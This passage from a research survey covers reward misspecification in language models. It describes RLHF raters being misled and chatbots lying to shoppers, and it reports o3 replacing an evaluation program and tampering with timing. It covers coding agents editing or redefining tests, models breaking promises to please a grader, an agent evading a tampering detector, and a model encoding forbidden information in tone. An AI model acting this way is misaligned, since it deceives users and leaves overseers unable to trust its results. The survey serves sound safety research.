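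In a second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install a package called NumPy. A successful NumPy installation produces no output by default. If the rater assumes with 90% probability that silence means success, the assistant learns to skip NumPy, because it gets credit for installing it anyway. If the rater puts that probability at only 10%, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the rater would prefer not to read.

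Lang and colleagues ran small experiments on these four cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal action in all four. They then gave the learning procedure the rater's true belief, so that it could interpret each judgement based on what the rater thought had happened. This produced the best action in every case except the first in the table, where the assistant still hid errors. They attributed the success in the second case to luck, because the feedback there did not determine the goal either. The clear improvement was in the two NumPy cases.

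### When feedback leaves the goal open

The exception arises because a correct model of the rater cannot supply information that the ratings lack. Suppose that a rater who sees a clean log gives probability 0.9 to "installed properly" and 0.1 to "error hidden", and that comparisons establish an average value of 9 for a clean log. A value of 10 for a proper installation and 0 for a hidden error would fit this average, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Values of 0 and 90 would fit equally well, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 90 = 9. An assistant that learns the first pair of values installs the software properly, while one that learns the second hides errors. Further comparisons involving clean logs cannot distinguish the two pairs, because both give the same average.

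The general result, which does not require deterministic observations, describes exactly what remains open. Write **B** for the table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Two return functions lead to the same choices if and only if, apart from a constant, their difference meets two conditions:

1. It averages to zero under the rater's belief for every observation. Mathematicians call the set of such differences the *kernel* of **B**.
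2. It can arise by adding up rewards for the individual states in each trajectory.

In the example, the second pair of values differs from the first by −10 and +90, so the weighted average change is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0. Lang and colleagues call the set of all differences that meet both conditions the *ambiguity*. In the CUDA case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The rater's choices determine only the average value of these two outcomes, so a return function can put an enormous value on succeeding with error messages off and still fit all the data. Some return functions that fit the data lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

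The ambiguity vanishes when the only difference that meets both conditions is zero. This happens when the rater sees everything. It also happens with noisy observations, provided that no trajectory's distribution over observations is a linear combination of the others' and that the rater is a Bayesian who gives every trajectory a nonzero prior probability.

The ambiguity can also vanish when the rater stays unsure about some observations, as in the NumPy example. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant stopped or that it silently installed NumPy. But returns are sums of rewards for individual states, and the states involved in stopping also appear in trajectories that the rater can identify with certainty. Those trajectories determine the value of stopping. The comparisons also determine the average value of the two possibilities, so the value of the silent installation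 follows. Similarly, in the example with the clean log, learning from some other comparison that a hidden error is worth 0 would be enough to show that a proper installation is worth 10.

In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs, **B**, exactly. If the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The bound on the errors in the returns grows with the size of the error in **B** and with a factor that becomes very large when **B** nearly leaves an ambiguity. The inferred goal may therefore still be badly wrong if the data barely determine it.

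The theory idealizes raters. People do not choose exactly by its formula, and nobody holds a probability distribution over every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues regard their assumptions as optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. Their analysis also leaves out assistants that describe their own work to the rater, which gives them another way to shape what the rater believes. The remedies they mention include adding some expensive evaluations with full information and letting raters question the model, though questioning helps only if the model's answers are reliable.

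### Experiments on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for the effect with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. In the question task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them.

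For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
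|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' actual correctness. Afterward, they made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

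These numbers, which looked like direct confirmation of the theory, are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the percentages in the table are weak evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

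In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Random checks can easily miss this behavior because an auditor who reads one conversation from each of 30 random users has a 55% chance of encountering no vulnerable users.

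*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between satisfaction and benefit more directly, in an experiment that trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot sees a full table of the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it is at most 1.

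A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied the training feedback. When it gave that feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and course advice. This is deceptive inflation in a setting where the rater observes mostly what the system says.

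### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues propose asking for feedback later. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, the shopper makes a decision after the conversation, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as the television arriving and turning out not to have 8K resolution. The shopper rates the chatbot only after this simulation.

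The chatbot can raise an immediate rating by lying, because that rating depends on what the shopper expects from the purchase. A rating in hindsight depends instead on an outcome drawn from the simulator, which determines what the product is like without receiving the conversation. Suppose that no television on offer has 8K resolution, but a lie makes the shopper 90% sure that one of them does. If a suitable purchase has a utility of 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0, the shopper expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying the television, while an honest answer would lead to no purchase and a utility of 0. In hindsight, the purchase gets −1. Even if the simulator wrongly treats the television as suitable 20% of the time, the lie gets an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an imperfect simulator can still remove the reward for lying.

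In a study with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
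| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so a developer looking only at them would have little reason to prefer the second chatbot. Training with hindsight feedback on shopping alone also raised scores on general tests of truthfulness. On the hallucination part of the TrustLLM benchmark, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback, and 0.43 after training with immediate feedback.

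In terms of the earlier theory, hindsight gives the rater another observation that separates trajectories that previously looked the same. This works only if the simulator has the missing information, which is easy to supply in a shop with a table of product features. The chatbot can't change the simulator's mistakes by talking, but training can still teach it to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. In the television example, training again rewards the lie if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of consequences.

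### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré keep the rater's limited view and try to interpret the ratings correctly. If a rater praises the robot hand while believing that it has grasped the ball, the praise should count in favour of grasping, whatever the hand was really doing. To apply this, one needs a model of the rater's beliefs that is simpler than a probability for every trajectory. Lang and Forré assume that people think in *features*, such as "the ball is in the hand", and that they value a trajectory by adding up its features:

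true return of ξ = Σ (strength of feature in ξ) × (weight of feature)

rating of o = Σ (strength the rater believes, given o) × (weight of feature)

The weights are the same in both lines. If the believed strengths are known, the weights can be inferred from the ratings and used to calculate the true return.

In one example, a rater judges four pieces of code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability that the rater misses. Because the rater never believes that a vulnerability is present, the ratings contain no information about how much weight the rater gives to vulnerabilities. A goal that rewards vulnerabilities therefore fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them.

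Adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice a vulnerability resolves this. Suppose the rater gives 5 to valid code that seems safe and 1 to valid code with a vulnerability they spotted. A vulnerability then has a weight of −4, so the code with the missed vulnerability is really worth 1, even though it also got a 5. This inference works despite the rater's mistake because the model of the rater includes that mistake.

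Lang and Forré prove a general version, in which the ambiguity vanishes if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes are present for some observation. In particular, raters must notice each possible bad feature at least some of the time. This is much less demanding than requiring them to notice it every time, but it doesn't help with harms that they never recognise.

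The method also requires knowing what the rater believes about each observation, and nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace an exact list if it can represent every combination of goals and ratings that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large language model whose internal activity might contain human concepts in a simple form. One copy would process what the rater saw, imitating the rater's understanding, and engineers would fit feature weights to its internal activity to predict the ratings. They would then apply the same weights to a second copy that processes the full trajectory.

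The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré call the imitation step its most speculative part. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. But a model imitating a mistaken person may still represent the truth internally, and the fitted weights would then attach the rating to what really happened, as ordinary RLHF does. The problem is easier when the rater lacks information that no amount of skill could recover from the observation. The first copy then only needs to be given what the rater saw, because it can't work out the missing facts either.

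## Goals defined on automated checks: evidence from language models

Much of the training that makes language models good at mathematics and programming uses no human rater. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call this *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A confident tone can sway a hurried human rater but does not affect a program that only runs code or compares numbers. Its weakness is that the score depends only on the few things the program's author wrote it to check.

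### What the program reads

For a mathematics problem, an *answer checker* compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Because it doesn't check the derivation, a random guess on a question with four options passes a quarter of the time. For code, developers write *unit tests*, which call the code with particular inputs and compare the results with expected values. If a function has five tests, a version that returns the right answers for those five inputs and wrong answers for all others still passes every test.

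Agents that carry out longer tasks often work in a *sandbox*, a simulated environment such as a copy of a shop's computer system. When the agent stops, a program compares the sandbox's final state with a target. Matching the target looks like a state-based objective. The sandbox's state is data, so a program could in principle read all of it, whereas no camera could capture the full state of the diamond room.

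In practice the check reads a selection. Let s_T be the final state, g(s_T) the values that the check reads from it, and g* the values it should find. The reward is then

R = 1 if g(s_T) = g*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent has to cancel an order and refund the customer. Thirty yes-or-no facts describe the shop, and the automated check reads only the ten that concern this order. The other twenty can take 2²⁰ combinations, so about a million final states earn the full reward. In some of them, the agent has also cancelled another customer's order. Comparing the whole database with a target state would rule those out, but the database may not record whether the agent lied to the customer.

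The function g is also software. If it runs inside the sandbox, or reads the database through a program the agent can edit, the agent can change what g returns without issuing any refund, so that the score no longer depends even on the ten facts.

### Tampering with a check and exploiting its gaps

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes both kinds of failure in OpenAI's model o3. METR uses "reward hacking" for any way of getting a high score by cheating. In one task, o3 tampered with the reward function by replacing the evaluation program with one that always reported success. In another, which rewarded fast code, it interfered with the timing so that its solution appeared to take almost no time. This was input tampering, because the scoring rule stayed the same but received a false reading.

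The solution to the speed task also found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. This exploited a gap in the check, which accurately measured whether the answer was correct but did not cover where it came from.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written task, so that no honest solution could pass. It sorted the ways agents passed anyway into four groups. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the test files alone but redefined when two values count as equal, so that the same line of the test computed something else. Both methods tamper with the scoring function. The remaining agents either recognised a test's input and returned the expected output, or kept a record of earlier calls and varied their answers accordingly. These two methods exploit gaps in the tests, which still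 run as written.

The fix depends on how the agent cheats. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them. This helped most with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it left the other three methods available. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, since an agent can't tailor its code to inputs it has never seen. It also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, where they had used the tests legitimately to find mistakes.

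### How often models cheat, and what changes it

METR found that an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was roughly 30%, and on one task o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have prompted the idea of an exploit and made one easier to find. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't show whether access to the scoring function caused the higher rate. Both rates may be too low, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

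Misunderstanding the task can't explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces some of the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned a reward hack in 80% of runs. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. The difference is three runs and could easily be chance, but the results show no sign that the request helped. People paid to do METR's tasks, with a bonus for high scores, almost never cheated in this way, though they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

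To measure cheating, Zhong and colleagues took problems from two established benchmarks, changed the tests to conflict with the written specification, and told agents that the specification had priority. Any pass then shows that the agent violated the specification, so they did not need a separate way to detect cheating. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software projects, they discarded altered tests that the code would pass with the known correct repair or with no repair.

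OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered value. Several changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change, on tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
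| Looser instructions (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% → 66% |
| Looser instructions (SWE-bench) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% → 55% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% → 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one (SWE-bench) | Average of all models | 33% → 38% |

The instructions mattered far more here than in METR's experiment, probably in part because the strictest wording told the model to stop and identify the faulty test, which gave it an acceptable way to end the task without passing. The option to ask for a human did the same. An agent with an unconditional drive to pass tests would not have asked for a human, because flagging a problem ended the attempt without a pass. GPT-5 and o3 usually did ask, although Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less.

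Developers could add a monitor that penalises cheating. Monitors built from language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. METR warns that training against such a monitor also rewards exploits that the monitor misses. METR thinks it would be more robust to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repair them.

The problem persists in newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, so hiding tests works only if the agent can't recover them.

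### Training with flawed checks

METR and Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, which received no reward for their scores. METR takes the models' behaviour as evidence of what earlier training reinforced. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, studies the training itself with four games, each with a built-in flaw. One has a proxy metric that a model can raise without doing the task, and another allows reward tampering. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

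Reward hacking emerges more easily in some settings than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which produced less reward hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. In separate experiments that trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so much more readily.

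In 2024, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* whether language models that learn mild forms of gaming, such as flattery, go on to tamper with their reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues published a study of reward hacking in production training in November 2025. Højmark and colleagues report that it showed that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour produces misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, partly prevents this. The exploits and their rewards can be the same with or without this prompt, so what the model learns seems to depend on whether it treats the exploit as something its developers oppose.

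### Whether training on a signal produces a goal about the signal

A model that exploits a check might have learned a set of tricks, or it might be trying to satisfy whatever scores it. In his 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argues that a trained agent need not care about reward, because reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward eventually, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying everything. A person who foresees becoming addicted to a drug can refuse to try it, so the drug never reinforces anything. Turner's argument is about what training produces, so it doesn't cover agents such as AIXI, which maximise predicted reward by definition.

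Critics replied that people are weak evidence, because reinforcement learning is only part of what goes on in a human brain. They also pointed out that a model may discover the difference between the task and the reward without exploring anything unusual. Real checks are imperfect, so ordinary training already includes attempts that fail at the task but score well. In those cases training favours a model that aims at the score over one that aims at the task. However, reward is a rather unnatural concept for a model to form a goal around, since it has no meaning outside training.

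The mathematics of selection helps to locate the disagreement. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how a trait spreads when the reward does not mention it. Let s be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

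ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in the simple case where a response has the same trait whichever version of the model produces it. If responses with the trait become more likely on average, the trait spreads, whether or not it causes the reward.

Suppose each question comes with a user's hint that is right 75% of the time. Half of a model's responses follow the hint, while the other half ignore it and are right 35% of the time. Overall, 55% of responses are right. An update then multiplies the probability of each right response by 1.09 and that of each wrong one by 0.89, which keeps the total probability at 1. The share of responses that follow the hint rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.09 + 0.25 × 0.89) = 0.52, although the reward depended only on correctness.

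Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. They rewarded only right answers and varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%. To measure the influence of hints, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test, and the equation closely matched the rise in hint-following.

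The reward did distinguish the two strategies in this experiment, since solving every problem would have earned full marks and following a hint that was right half the time earned only half. But a weak model could copy a letter far more easily than it could learn arithmetic, so it learned to copy first. The resulting goal, if it is one, refers to the hint in the prompt and not to the reward. MIRI's overview describes a case from OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The models trained on it learned to mention them, and later models learned from those outputs. None of this required the models to have information about the reward model. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined more than 100 training sequences and likewise found that salient features of the training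 tasks affect which goals agents carry into new environments.

This evidence supports Turner, but reward-seeking is itself a trait that selection can spread. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, while copying a hint helps only in tasks that have hints. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with habits that score well without any thought of reward. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety lets it dominate. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

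Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about such changes. With these measurements, researchers could examine the dispute over reward-seeking in particular training runs. They would still need to experiment on a given model to show that it has acquired the goal of seeking reward.

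Such selection could also favour targets other than the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of motives that training favours about equally. A model that cares about passing the tests would get the same training reward as one that cares about the reward number, because passing the tests causes that number. The two would behave differently only if they could change the number without passing the tests.

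### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on these beliefs.

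The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on this information. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the evaluators want to see. Each set of documents gives the grader and some other authority opposite preferences. Otherwise, a model might infer that users want what the grader rewards, which would be another explanation for its behaviour. A second copy of the model learns the same preferences swapped between the grader and the other authority.

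Let R₁ be how often a model writes code in a certain style after learning that the grader prefers that style and users prefer the alternative, and let R₂ be how often it does so after learning the reverse. The measure is

Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The styles, such as single or double quotation marks, don't affect whether the code works.

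Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right one in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from an o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over a fictional European law rose during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read about anyone's preferences.

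In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it learned instead that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, the rate was 9%. For an early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. A task that tempted the model to falsify reports showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty, even when it had learned that its developers wanted honesty.

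Training on exploits strengthens the effect. Redwood Research had used unit tests to train two open models, which learned to pass by editing the test files. In short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one code style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so these models had learned something broader than how to edit a test file. The larger effect in gpt-oss-120b fits EleutherAI's observation that GPT-OSS models readily generalise hacking.

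These results are evidence against the claim that trained models never aim at reward, which is one way to read Turner's title. They are compatible with his claim that training need not produce such an aim. The o3 evidence comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs in the right way. Still, the simplest reading of the two studies is that the outcome varies with the model and its training.

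The measure also doesn't show why a model seeks reward. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other aim. Both kinds of model would break the promise when the grader rewards doing so, and both count as reward-seekers under the definition. They would differ once the grader could no longer affect anything else they cared about, because only the first would still have a reason to satisfy it. A late o3 checkpoint that breaks a promise to please its grader also still treats the grader's preferences as fixed. The experiments did not give models a chance to take lasting control of their reward, as the agent in the argument by Cohen and colleagues does.

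## Feedback given before the consequences are seen

Raters and automated checks usually score an action after it has had some effect, so a system can arrange what they see. Several proposals still use human judgement as the score but collect it before the action is taken, based only on the present situation and the proposed action. In the diamond room, an owner who checks the camera feed afterwards may be satisfied by a photograph of the diamond hung in front of the camera, but would object to the plan to hang it if asked beforehand.

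### Choosing what an overseer would approve of

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in a 2014 essay, which also appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In his proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its *overseer*, a person called Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate actions himself because Arthur predicts his ratings.

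An agent that plans to win Hugh's approval later might deceive him, since a deceived Hugh could be very pleased. Arthur instead considers what Hugh would think now of a plan to deceive him. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares Arthur to Dewey's observation-utility agent, which gains nothing by editing its utility function. Arthur likewise gains nothing by changing Hugh's mind, because he judges actions by the present Hugh's standards.

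Christiano expects mistakes in this design to be fairly harmless. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work but doesn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals. The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano recommends ratings that reflect the stakes. If a needless detour gets 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing bridge still gets 0, the detour has a slightly higher expected rating.

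Arthur also has to learn what Hugh approves of, possibly from ratings that Hugh enters into a record. The record is an observation, and Christiano notes that someone other than Hugh might write in it. If Arthur predicts forged entries, the prediction can change his behaviour before anyone has made them, and that change might even give the forger access. Christiano would not use this version where the stakes are high.

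### Rating an action the agent did not take

Training on real ratings creates a more immediate problem. If an action interferes with the channel that carries the ratings, its own rating may arrive inflated. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by having the supervisor rate a different action from the one the agent takes. Each training step goes as follows:

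1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy π: an action a to take, and a query k for the supervisor to rate.
3. It takes a, which leads to a new state s′. The supervisor gives k the rating δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is any distortion that the new state adds.
5. It changes the policy's settings θ by α · d · ∇log π(k | s). The last factor is the direction that makes k more probable, and α sets the size of the step.

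Because a and k are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

E[d · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. On average, the distortion therefore has no effect on what the agent learns.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. An agent rated on its own actions gets 1 for work and 10 for tampering. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about work and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about tampering. Work is still rated 1 higher than tampering, so training makes it more common.

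The proof requires the distortion to add the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings because an action might raise only its own ratings, as a persuasive speech in favour of tampering could. If tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries average 10p when the agent tampers with probability p. Work is then rated higher only while p is below 0.1. This fits their suggestion that the method may still succeed if the probability of choosing such actions is small enough at each step.

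They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes each rating, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

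| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

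The last agent had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% even without decoupling. The agents trained this way tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

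The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents performed as well with the detector as with a supervisor that did not try to recognise tampering.

That supervisor was a neural network trained beforehand on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed accurate approval and did not test whether people can provide it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also acknowledge in *REALab* that the blocks are less involved in the task than people would be in a real one, which makes tampering less likely in the experiment.

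### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Decoupling deals with single actions that corrupt their own ratings. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses strategies whose steps earn reward only in combination. For example, printing a photograph of the diamond earns no reward until the system hangs it up. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the printing with the later reward, so it can reinforce a plan that nobody judged as a whole.

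MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favours the action with the highest sum of present and expected later rewards. MONA favours the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't affect the score of a. In the causal diagrams used for reward tampering, this removes every path from the action through later states to a reward that counts. The agent can still act on long plans, but it learns only the steps that an overseer expects to be useful.

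Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, it wrote code that sorted the list. It received less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

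In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only that summary to decide whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training scored higher than the finances alone would allow, because it described the same facts more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

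The penalty may not have caused this concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes, while with MONA it learned to push in only one. MONA also successfully retrained an agent that always blocked the camera at the start, so it can remove this behavior as well as prevent it.

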